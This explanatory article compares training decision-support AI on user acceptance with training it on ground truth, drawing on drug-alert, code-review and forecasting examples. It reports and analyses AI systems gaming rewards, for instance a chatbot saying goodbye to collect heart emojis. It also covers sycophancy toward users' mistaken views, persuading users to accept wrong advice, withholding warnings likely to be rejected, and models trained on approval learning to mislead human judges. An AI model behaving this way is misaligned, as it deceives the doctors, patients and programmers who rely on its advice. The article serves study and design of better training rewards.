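# Training decision-support AI on ground truth rather than on whether people accept its advice

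## What does it mean to train an adviser on acceptance or on ground truth?

Decision-support AI, or an *adviser* for short, is software that recommends, warns or predicts while a person makes the decision. To improve an adviser, its developers need a record of which advice was good. They can use *acceptance*, which is a recorded sign that the user took the advice or liked it, such as a click, a code change or a thumbs-up. Or they can use *ground truth*, which is the fact that the advice was about, established without relying on the user's agreement. The two records overlap if people take good advice more often than bad, but training hard on one can still fail to improve the other.

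The drug-interaction warning is a familiar adviser in medicine. When a doctor orders a drug that could react badly with one the patient already takes, a message interrupts the order. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (Biady, Lee and colleagues, 2024) says these messages explain the interaction and its possible harm, and often recommend monitoring, a different dose or stopping a drug. If the doctor cancels the order, the doctor has accepted the advice. The ground truth is whether the combination would harm this patient.

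In code review, someone comments on a proposed change to a program before the team adopts it, and AI systems now write many of these comments. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less but returns −3 when it receives −3. After a reviewer points this out, the programmer may mark the comment as resolved even if the fault remains. Marking the comment as resolved is acceptance, while the ground truth is whether the fault is gone.

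Policy Options reprints, with the sensitive details removed, a forecast in which human intelligence analysts gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. An AI adviser can produce the same kind of forecast. A minister may find it convincing when it is made, and six months later it will be known whether there has been a war.

### How a reward changes a model

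The simplest method is supervised learning. Developers show the model a case and the answer they want, then adjust the model's internal numbers to make that answer more probable. The procedure is the same whether the answer is "this combination harmed the patient" or "the doctor cancelled the order".

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that developers need this method when they see only the result of the action the model took. For example, sending a message to one department shows whether that department was the right one but nothing about the others. When the correct label is available, supervised training reaches the same optimum with less noise.

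Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a working case, a code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by speaking up only when $p$ exceeds 25%. Whether the code works enters this formula only through the programmer's decision to accept it.

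Human ratings are often too scarce to score every answer, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta did this with the heart emoji that users could attach to a chatbot's message. About 0.1% of messages received one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would receive a heart, then used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward.

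The last method is selection. In best-of-N sampling, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes, a model writes several answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Companies also select among whole models by giving different versions to different users and comparing the feedback. A team that ships whichever version gets more thumbs-up is optimising for acceptance, even if it never writes down a reward.

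In all of these methods the signal is usually a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and it can stop tracking that goal once a model is optimised for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says developers use proxies because true human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the reward without doing what the designer meant it to encourage. Meta's experiment is a fairly clear example. The most heavily optimised chatbot received 28% more hearts, while its score from a separate helpfulness model fell by 16%. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and the chatbot began saying goodbye for no reason, with the share of messages containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.8%. Han and colleagues add that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The hearts came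 mostly from companionship and casual chat, so the figures don't apply to drug warnings, but the same mechanism could operate there.

The same problem can arise with proxies other than an emoji. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that if a proxy differs from the true reward in more than form, and neither is constant, there is some behaviour that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The proof does not show whether training will produce that behaviour.

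### From the click to the outcome

Between the click and the truth lie several intermediate signals, here in rough order of distance from the truth.

| Signal | Drug warning | Code comment | War forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click or thumbs-up | Doctor presses "cancel" | Programmer marks the comment resolved | Reader rates the report useful |
| Advice followed | Doctor orders the recommended blood test | Programmer rewrites the line | Ministry changes its plans |
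| Expert's later rating | Pharmacist reviews the patient's chart | Senior engineer rereads the comment | Second analyst grades the forecast |
| Test result | Blood test shows harm or none | Automated check passes or fails | New imagery shows troops massing or not |
| Eventual outcome | Patient suffers harm or doesn't | Software fails in use or doesn't | War starts within six months or doesn't |

Clicks take almost no extra effort to collect because the product already records them. Cursor's suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jackson and colleagues need only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather the data for the next. Researchers use the same signal. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice and treats an AI's review comment as useful if a human resolved it.

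Finding out whether people followed the advice takes more work, and it can show that many didn't. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied 24,849 drug interaction warnings in primary care practices in Boston. Doctors who overrode a warning had to give a reason, most often that they would monitor the patient. The researchers checked the charts for 121 of these promises and found the monitoring in 43. In code, an edit to the lines a comment refers to doesn't prove that the fault was fixed. Alenezi simulated the histories of small programs and applied a crude rule that counts a comment as resolved once the commented lines have changed. Among the states in which the fault was still present, the rule counted 72.9% as resolved. Because the histories were simulated, they show that this error can easily happen, but not how often it happens in real projects.

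Expert rating takes hours of skilled work. Slight's team reviewed 496 of nearly 15,000 overrides, all from the 62 doctors who overrode warnings most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. Even in this unrepresentative sample, a rejection alone did not show whether a warning was safe to dismiss, since about a third were not. Lambert estimates that collecting human preferences for general-purpose language models costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. He also points out that the preferred answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown.

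Tests come closer to ground truth. Medical tests take time. Slight's team set deadlines for ordering a follow-up test that ranged from three days for methotrexate, a drug that can suppress the bone marrow, to twelve weeks for creatine kinase, a marker of muscle damage. An automated check on code may run in a fraction of a second, but writing a good one takes effort. For example, a check that tries only −3 will pass a program that rejects −3 but wrongly accepts zero. Alenezi's procedure, which reruns its checks whenever relevant code changes, wrongly cleared faults at a rate of 0.11.

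The eventual outcome is the slowest to arrive. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored over 1,500 forecasts from about six years of one unit's work against events. A two-hour training loop can run some 2,000 times before a single six-month forecast can be scored. That difference largely explains why acceptance is appealing as a reward. People can also record outcomes wrongly.

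### Two advisers

Suppose two advisers each handle 100 cases, and that someone later establishes which answers were right.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right answers | 80 | 65 |
| Right answers that users accept | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 35 |
| Wrong answers that users accept | 5 | 25 |
| Total acceptance | 65 | 80 |

A developer who has only the click log sees that users accepted A's advice 65 times and B's 80 times, and picks B. Cursor's simplified formula, which gives A 40 points over the 100 cases and B 55, leads to the same choice. Giving one point for each right answer would result in 80 points for A and 65 for B, and the developer would pick A.

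B's 15-point lead in acceptance comes entirely from wrong answers. Users accept 20 more wrong answers from B than from A, which is five times as many, and five fewer right ones. A does better on both counts, so it is the better adviser however we weigh benefits against harms, provided that accepted right answers help, accepted wrong ones hurt and rejected advice changes nothing.

Comparing how often users accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones exposes this. A's users accept 75% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones, so their choices are a good indication of whether an answer is correct. B's users accept 85% of its right answers and 71% of its wrong ones, so their choices are a much weaker indication. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates reliance on AI separately for right and wrong answers, and counts only cases in which the person's own judgement first differed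 from the AI's, since someone who already agreed had nothing to accept. Calculating the two rates requires knowing which answers were wrong, which a click log doesn't record.

### Scoring a probability

Marking forecasts right or wrong works poorly. If an adviser puts the chance of war at 10% and no war comes, the forecast was neither right nor wrong. Developers need a *proper scoring rule*, which scores probability forecasts so that honest reporting gives the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Researchers call a forecast that does affect the outcome a performative prediction. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) gives the strict version of the rule, in which only reporting the forecaster's true probability gives the best expected score.

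The standard example is the Brier score, $(r-y)^2$, where $r$ is the reported probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Take an adviser whose evidence supports a 10% chance of war:

- If it reports 10%, its expected penalty is $0.1 \times 0.9^2 + 0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.09$.
- If it reports 30%, perhaps to make the reader pay attention, the penalty is $0.1 \times 0.7^2 + 0.9 \times 0.3^2 = 0.13$.
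- If it reports 0%, to sound decisive, the penalty is $0.1 \times 1^2 + 0.9 \times 0^2 = 0.10$.

In general, if the true probability is $p$ and the adviser reports $r$, the expected penalty is $p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$. The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when $r = p$. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a language model with this penalty. The model states a probability and, once the event resolves, receives the negative Brier score as its reward.

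A plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise lacks this property. The reward is the same whether the model barely leaned towards the answer or claimed to be certain, so *Narrow Decision Models* predicts that it will lead to overconfidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) keeps the point for a correct answer but subtracts a Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is $p^2$, where $p$ is its chance of being right, so answers more likely to be right always have a higher expected reward. This isn't true with a logarithmic penalty, which gives an even-odds guess an expected reward of about −0.19, but gives 0 to an answer the model knows is wrong and states with zero confidence.

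### Three suspected distortions

Researchers and developers worry that rewarding acceptance might encourage three habits. One is *persuasion*, which means changing what the user believes or does. Good advisers also persuade people, but persuasion is harmful when it works equally well for wrong advice. Acceptance depends on presentation, which leaves some room for harmful persuasion. The 20 clinicians whom Biady and colleagues interviewed said that the wording and layout of a warning affected whether they read it.

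*Sycophancy* is fitting advice to what the user believes or wants to hear, even when that makes the advice less accurate. The word became widely familiar in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward, and that this probably contributed to the problem, along with other changes.

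*Omission* is withholding correct advice because the user is likely to reject it. Cursor's formula deliberately rewards silence when acceptance looks unlikely, which is sensible for code suggestions because unwanted ones distract people. It is less suitable for drug warnings. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports 850,672 medication alerts in one record system in 2023, of which staff overrode 98%. Cursor's formula would give those alerts an average reward of −0.23, so a system that never warned anybody would score better. A Brier reward can remove this incentive to stay silent. One version in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* gives a missing forecast a penalty of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%, and an honest forecast never has a higher expected penalty than that.

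## Why would an adviser rewarded for acceptance learn to persuade or flatter?

Whether somebody accepts a piece of advice depends on whether the advice is right, on how well it fits what they already thought, and on how convincingly the adviser puts it. A rough way to write this down is

$$\text{log-odds of acceptance} = k + aR + bF + cW,$$

where $R$ is 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong, $F$ measures its fit with the user's prior view, and $W$ measures how convincing the wording is. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ measure how strongly users respond to each. If users can't tell right advice from wrong, $a$ is zero, however much the difference matters to them. Convincing wording helps wrong advice as much as right advice in this model, which is the harmful kind of persuasion.

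An adviser rewarded for acceptance earns the same reward whether users accept its advice because it is right, because it sounds sure, or because it matches what they already think. Training therefore tends to strengthen whichever of these is easiest to improve. Making a drug adviser right more often may require better data on interactions, which could take years to collect, while making it sound surer takes only a few words. Matching the user's opinion is also easy, because users often reveal it in the question. A doctor who asks "this combination is fine, isn't it?" has shown the adviser which answer they expect.

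An adviser can learn to persuade or flatter without intending to deceive, because training favours high-scoring answers whether or not the model represents anything about the user's beliefs. A developer who tests ten wordings of a warning and keeps the one that doctors dismiss least often also ends up with persuasive wording, with no AI involved.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human feedback makes a model agree more with users who are mistaken. Suppose a share $p$ of its answers agree with the mistake before training. In their idealised version of training, each answer's probability grows in proportion to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. If this factor is on average $w$ times as large for agreeing answers as for correcting ones, the share of agreeing answers becomes

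$$p' = \frac{pw}{pw + 1 - p}.$$

With $p$ at 20% and $w$ at 5, agreement rises to 56%. If $w$ is below 1, agreement falls. If the model never agrees with the mistake before training, there is no agreement for training to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score replies higher for agreeing with a user's mistake. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with the models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

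Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worse when the same person asks the question and rates the answer, because a rater who shares the misconception will prefer to see it confirmed. They did not test this. If they are right, decision support is especially prone to the problem, because the doctor who holds the opinion usually accepts or rejects the advice.

### When the argument fails

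The argument is weak where users can easily check advice. Suppose that when users don't check, they accept a correct but plainly worded answer 50% of the time and a wrong but polished one 80% of the time, and that when they do check, they always reach the correct verdict. If users check a share $v$ of answers, they accept the plain one at a rate of $v + 0.5(1-v)$ and the polished one at $0.8(1-v)$. They accept the correct answer more often once $v$ exceeds about 23%. This assumes that the wording doesn't affect how often people check, which is doubtful, since a confident answer may seem less in need of checking.

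It is also weak where users soon see the consequences and can hold them against the adviser. How much this helps depends on the details of the feedback, discussed below in the argument from repeated use.

Lastly, training can't make a model more persuasive if the model can't vary its output. For example, a program that prints a fixed text for each pair of drugs can't learn more persuasive wording. But fixed wording is not enough to prevent this if the model still chooses when to give advice or which of two recommendations to give, because an adviser with only two possible messages can be very persuasive.

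### Persuading a rational patient

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that an adviser can manipulate even someone who reasons perfectly and knows what the adviser is doing. Its example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts. The numbers in that example also apply to a hospital.

Of 100 patients who look alike, 30 would benefit from surgery. The adviser can tell which ones, but the patients can't. A patient agrees to surgery if the chance of benefit is at least 50%, which means they consider a needless operation as bad as a missed one. Without an adviser, each patient sees a 30% chance of benefit and declines.

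Suppose 30 of 100 patients need surgery. An honest adviser recommends it to those 30, and all of them accept. An adviser that maximises acceptance recommends it to the same 30 and to 30 of the other 70. Patients who get this recommendation know that 30 of the 60 will benefit, and a 50% chance is enough for them to agree.

| | Accept surgery | Needless operations | Missed operations | Right decisions |
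|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No adviser | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Honest adviser | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Acceptance-maximising adviser | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The acceptance-maximising adviser doubles its reward, but the patients make no more right decisions than they would without advice. It uses its knowledge only to work out how many needless operations it can recommend before its recommendation stops being worth following. If it added one more, only 30 of 61 patients would benefit (49%), and every patient would decline.

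If a share $\mu$ of patients would benefit and patients demand at least a chance $t$ of benefiting, where $\mu < t$, the adviser can get a share $\mu/t$ of them to accept. Warier patients therefore get fewer needless operations. At a threshold of 75%, the adviser gets 40 acceptances, and only 10 of the operations are needless. Yet these patients are still no better off than without advice. Someone who demands 75% certainty regards a needless operation as three times as bad as a missed one, so 10 needless operations are as bad for them as the 30 missed ones they would have had without advice. At any threshold, the adviser keeps the entire benefit of its information.

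Real patients differ in how much certainty they demand, so acceptance would decline gradually instead of collapsing at the 61st recommendation. Training would then find the best policy more easily, because small changes in how freely the adviser recommends surgery would produce small changes in reward.

### How far does a trained model meet the commitment assumption?

The result depends on *commitment*, meaning that the adviser fixes its policy in advance and sticks to it, and the patient knows what it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where this is realistic, including clinical trials, whose designers must register the plan before enrolling anyone, and rating agencies that choose a procedure for scoring hospitals.

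A trained model meets part of the assumption. Its parameters stay fixed between updates, so it can't abandon its policy halfway through a consultation because a patient looks easy to convince. But patients usually don't know how often it recommends surgery to people who don't need it. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, argue that *cheap talk* therefore describes a language-model adviser better. In cheap talk, the adviser can send any message without penalty, the user can't verify the messages, and the adviser has made no binding promise about what they mean.

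With cheap talk instead of commitment, the hospital's adviser would say "operate" to everyone because it gains from every acceptance. Rational patients would expect this and ignore the advice, so nobody would have surgery. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating with the same rational patients gives the adviser more than commitment does, so 60 is the maximum.

The ceiling doesn't protect patients who wrongly assume that the adviser is honest. If all 100 patients assume this, it can recommend surgery to every one of them and they will all accept, though 70 of the operations will be needless. This seems a more realistic danger than either of the textbook cases, since most people who use an AI adviser don't know what its developers rewarded. Publishing how often its recommendations are right would bring the situation closer to commitment. Rational patients would then limit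 the adviser to 60 acceptances, which is still twice as many as an honest one gets.

An adviser can learn to persuade users without knowing in advance what they want. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) studies an algorithm that starts with no knowledge of its users' preferences or of how common each condition is. Its only feedback after each round is what the user did. It still learns to persuade, in the sense that its average shortfall from the best possible persuasion policy shrinks towards zero over time. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a similar problem in which users have their own evidence, such as a second opinion, and the adviser doesn't initially know how reliable that evidence is. A log of acceptances provides the kind of feedback these algorithms use, although they vary their policies far more systematically than ordinary training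 does.

Telling a model that it would benefit from misleading someone has much less effect than training it on that incentive. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to send a message about it to a receiver who wanted to guess it. The models were told that their payoff would be highest if the guess was too high by a small amount, the bias, which was at most 0.12. In theory, the most such a sender can credibly convey is which of a few intervals the number falls in, with as few as two intervals when the bias is largest. The models mostly announced the number plus the bias, which a receiver can easily subtract. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. These models had not been trained on the payoff, so the experiment doesn't show what an acceptance reward would do. It does suggest that describing a reward in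 a prompt is a poor substitute for training on it, and that developers can't test a reward's effects that way.

### Two economic models of flattery

In the surgery example, the patients have no opinion that the adviser could flatter. Economists have modelled flattery separately, mostly in workplaces and the news. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) considers a firm that can't measure the quality of a worker's judgement directly and relies on a supervisor's subjective evaluation. The worker then has an incentive to conform to the supervisor's opinion. This incentive arises even if the supervisor doesn't enjoy agreement, because the firm has to reward effort somehow and can only compare the worker's report with the supervisor's own opinion.

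*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic model. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity, and a worker can investigate to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss has to pay the worker according to how close the two estimates are. This works as long as the worker has no idea what the boss thinks, because the worker's best guess at the boss's estimate is then the worker's best guess at the truth. It fails when the worker can pick up hints about the boss's estimate.

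Suppose an adviser is estimating the right dose of a drug. Its evidence points to 60 mg, and the doctor's phrasing hints at an opinion of around 120 mg. Let the adviser's evidence have an error variance of 1, the doctor's opinion a variance of 4, and the hint a further variance of 1 as a guide to that opinion, with all errors independent and nothing else known about the dose. The hint is then a measurement of the right dose with variance 5. Weighting each source by the inverse of its variance, the most accurate estimate is

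$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 60 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 120 = 70 \text{ mg}.$$

If the reward is closeness to the doctor's opinion, the adviser has to estimate that opinion instead. Its evidence predicts the opinion with variance 5 and the hint predicts it with variance 1, so the weights swap places and the best report is

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\times 60 + \tfrac{5}{6}\times 120 = 110 \text{ mg}.$$

The doctor, who has the worse information, gets back something close to their own opinion and may take it as independent confirmation.

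A boss could avoid this by keeping quiet until the worker has reported, but *Why Yes Men* argues that bosses surrounded by yes-men make their views known, perhaps because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. People who consult an AI adviser also tend to mention what they think, though probably just because it is part of explaining the problem.

Economists disagree about whether better incentives can solve this. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to drop incentive pay altogether, so that workers have no reason to distort their reports. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. Conformity would then result from the particular reward rather than from subjective evaluation itself. That is encouraging in principle,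 but rewarding clicks on "accept" is much cruder than an optimal contract.

The other model comes from Gentzkow and Shapiro's "Media Bias and Reputation" (2006), in which people judge a source's quality by how well it agrees with what they already believe. This is reasonable, because when a newspaper reports something you are fairly sure is false, the most likely explanation is often that the newspaper is unreliable. As Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains, slanted news can therefore arise even if readers don't want their beliefs confirmed and reporters have no views to promote.

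In a simplified example, a doctor is 80% sure that a drug combination is safe and thinks the adviser is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or useless (no better than a coin toss). The doctor therefore expects an excellent adviser to say "safe" with probability 80% and a useless one with probability 50%. Hearing "safe" raises the doctor's confidence that the adviser is excellent from 50% to 62%, while hearing "dangerous" lowers it to 29%.

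Suppose the adviser's evidence makes it 75% likely that the combination is dangerous. If the doctor never learns the truth, saying "safe" is better for the adviser's reputation. If the doctor always learns the truth, the adviser's reputation ends up at 67% if it was right and zero if it was wrong, so saying "dangerous" is better. When the doctor finds out less than about half the time, an adviser rewarded for being trusted does best to suppress its own evidence. This simplified version leaves out that a doctor who understood the incentive would put less weight on the adviser's agreement, but Gentzkow and Shapiro find that slant persists even when readers understand it.

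### Keeping quiet

A reward that penalises rejected advice leads to omission, and Cursor's 25% threshold is one case of a general rule. If an accepted warning earns $g$, a rejected one costs $l$, and silence earns nothing, then a warning with acceptance probability $p$ is worth giving only if

$$p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

The condition doesn't include the chance that the warning is right. If 90 of 100 warnings are right and doctors accept 20 of the 100, regardless of which are right, about 18 patients avoid a harmful combination. An adviser that gains a point for each acceptance and loses a point for each rejection would score −60, but it would have scored zero if it had given no warnings.

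A reward based on consequences gives a different rule. Suppose a warning is right with probability $q$ and heeded with probability $p$, heeding a right warning adds $v$ to the reward, and each interruption subtracts $k$. Ignoring any harm from heeding a wrong warning, the adviser should speak when $qpv > k$. A low chance of acceptance still counts against speaking, because an unheeded warning only wastes time, but a large enough $v$ can outweigh it.

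An adviser can gain by withholding information even when there is no penalty for rejection. In a version of the surgery example where 60 of the 100 patients would benefit, patients who are told nothing each see a 60% chance of benefit and agree to surgery. An adviser rewarded for each operation would therefore get 100 operations by saying nothing and only 60 by telling patients the truth.

Advisers may also replace the best advice with something easier to accept. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, model an adviser who knows the merits of several projects and shares the decision-maker's preferences among them, but ignores the value of rejecting them all. When doing so is moderately attractive to the decision-maker, the adviser leans towards projects that look better, even when a different one would be better for both. A medical adviser in this position might recommend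 a familiar drug over a more effective but unfamiliar one, fearing that the patient would otherwise refuse treatment. The adviser in this model largely shares the decision-maker's goals, so rewarding acceptance alone would presumably make the problem worse.

### Does repeated use punish bad advisers?

A natural objection is that people stop listening to advisers who let them down. Block (2001) makes this point about firms in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, arguing that those that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. He is arguing for markets over governments, and largely assumes that this feedback occurs.

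Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, examine the feedback more carefully. A seller tells a series of customers whether a product is good. One product in three is good, and customers leave reviews that are accurate with probability $r$. After a bad review, customers ignore the seller for a while, which is what keeps the seller from lying. But honest sellers also get bad reviews by mistake, and customers have to punish these too, since they can't tell them apart. The honest seller's average payoff per customer is

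$$\frac{2r-1}{3r}.$$

With perfect reviews, this is one third, which means a sale for every good product. It falls to 0.22 when reviews are right 75% of the time, and to zero when they are no better than chance and communication breaks down. Medical outcomes are like noisy reviews. A patient who needed an operation may do badly after it, and one who didn't need it may recover and feel grateful.

Reputation doesn't necessarily produce honesty even when it works. The published version of the article, *Persuasion for the long run*, finds that a record made of coarse summary statistics, like online star ratings, can sustain any arrangement the seller prefers to one-off cheap talk, including the kind of persuasion in the surgery example. Summary statistics can still help in practice. Best and Quigley cite research on a 2002 rule that made American brokerages publish the overall distribution of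 their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations then fell from 60% to 42%, though other reforms of the period may have contributed.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, drop both the commitment and the assumption that users know the adviser's policy. Users instead learn from experience how to respond to each message. Over many rounds the adviser can still get about as much as it would with commitment, which in the surgery example is about 60 acceptances per 100 patients. It can recommend surgery to the 30 patients who need it and 29 of the 70 who don't. Its recommendations are then right slightly more often than wrong, so people learn to follow them. Learning from outcomes stops the adviser from getting all 100 acceptances, which it could get if people trusted it blindly. This protection can fail when there are more than two choices.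 Lin and Chen construct a case in which users who favour whatever has worked best on average lose significantly more to an adviser that changes its policy over time.

People learn from experience, then, to ignore an adviser that is worse than nothing, but they need something to compare an adviser with before they will demand one that is as good as it could be. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict that competition between independent news outlets can reduce slant, and a rival adviser could likewise expose the 29 needless operations. But Cummins and Nyman (2013) find that competition can turn employees into yes-men when a firm ranks them against each other, and that individual contracts reduce the problem. Choosing whichever version of a model gets the most thumbs-up is closer to ranking employees than to a market in which competitors uncover each other's mistakes.

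The learning in Lin and Chen's model also requires a lot of feedback. Users must find out how well each decision turned out, or at least get an unbiased estimate, and they must face the same kind of decision many times. With standard learning methods, the guaranteed limit on a user's average loss shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) also assumes users must estimate the adviser's policy from experience. A programmer who accepts dozens of suggestions a day can learn this way, and a surgeon or a hospital that keeps records might, but a patient who has one operation can't.

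Losing users' trust can discourage an adviser from giving bad advice only if it also lowers the adviser's reward. In Best and Quigley's model, the seller cares about future sales and so has a reason to keep customers' trust. A reward that scores each click separately doesn't account for later losses of trust. If a doctor accepts bad advice in January and stops using the adviser in June, the January click still counts as a success, and a developer who retrains on recent clicks in the meantime will have reinforced the behaviour that drove the doctor away. Rewarding continued use over several months would make training account for some of that loss, but only if users discovered within that time that the advice was bad.

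## What do experiments show when models are trained on human approval?

To find out whether training on approval makes a model more misleading, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer and the people judging the model don't. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used such tasks in an influential experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, small even for 2024, and paid people to judge the models' answers before and after training.

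One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem from a set called APPS. The program counted as correct if it passed all the automated tests for that problem, 34 on average.

Wen and colleagues wanted correctness, but they trained the models on a cheap automatic imitation of human approval. For QuALITY, they tried a task-specific reward model, which had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one, which had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For APPS, a pilot study showed that judges typically wrote two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. This rule had a correlation of 0.59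 with the judges' verdicts, which was close to the judges' correlation with each other (0.63) and higher than the correlation between their verdicts and actual correctness (0.49).

Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to questions about a passage. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, and they had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

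| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but the judges' *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs they took to be right, rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time.

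Carelessness doesn't explain the rise in judges' errors. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the set-up, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the evidence the model invented looked more convincing. The model's programs also became harder to read, so the judges had to rely more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but was clearly laid out, and the judge could easily find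 the fault.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on the model trained on human approval. This fits the idea that a model can learn to mislead without intending to, though a better detector might have succeeded.

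The effect might have been smaller if the judges had had more time. A QuALITY passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at a normal speed, so the judges could check only part of it within the time limit. Wen and colleagues didn't test other limits, but many people who use decision support are also short of time.

### Training the same models on correctness

The most direct evidence on whether to train for acceptance or ground truth is in an appendix to the same paper, where Wen and colleagues rewarded the same models for correctness instead. The question-answering model earned a reward only if it chose the right answer, and the programming model only if its program passed every test. The judges then assessed a random sample of 160 of the original 250 questions.

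Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. The false positive rate increased much less than under the approval-based rewards. This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning makes models misleading under every reward. The results also suggest that a developer who compared the models by approval could easily have picked the less accurate one.

In programming, the judges became more confident and better calibrated, meaning that their confidence was a better guide to whether the program worked. In question answering, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did nothing to improve the explanation. The judges generally found the explanations unconvincing and often answered that they were unsure. Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as not approving, so part of the reason wrong answers misled fewer people is probably that the model was bad at arguing for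 any answer, including right ones.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm mistakes do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser trained on correctness is right in 80 of 100 cases, and that users accept half of its right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones. They then act on 40 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Suppose an adviser trained on approval is right in 60 cases, and users accept 80% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. They then act on 48 right answers and 28 wrong ones. The adviser trained on correctness leads to 8 fewer good decisions and 24 fewer bad ones, so it is better if the harm from a bad decision is more than a third of the benefit from a good one.

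### A reward model that never read the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the experiment's code and found serious problems with the question-answering part. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was true. In the formula for the log-odds of acceptance, this amounts to setting $a$, the weight on being right, to zero.

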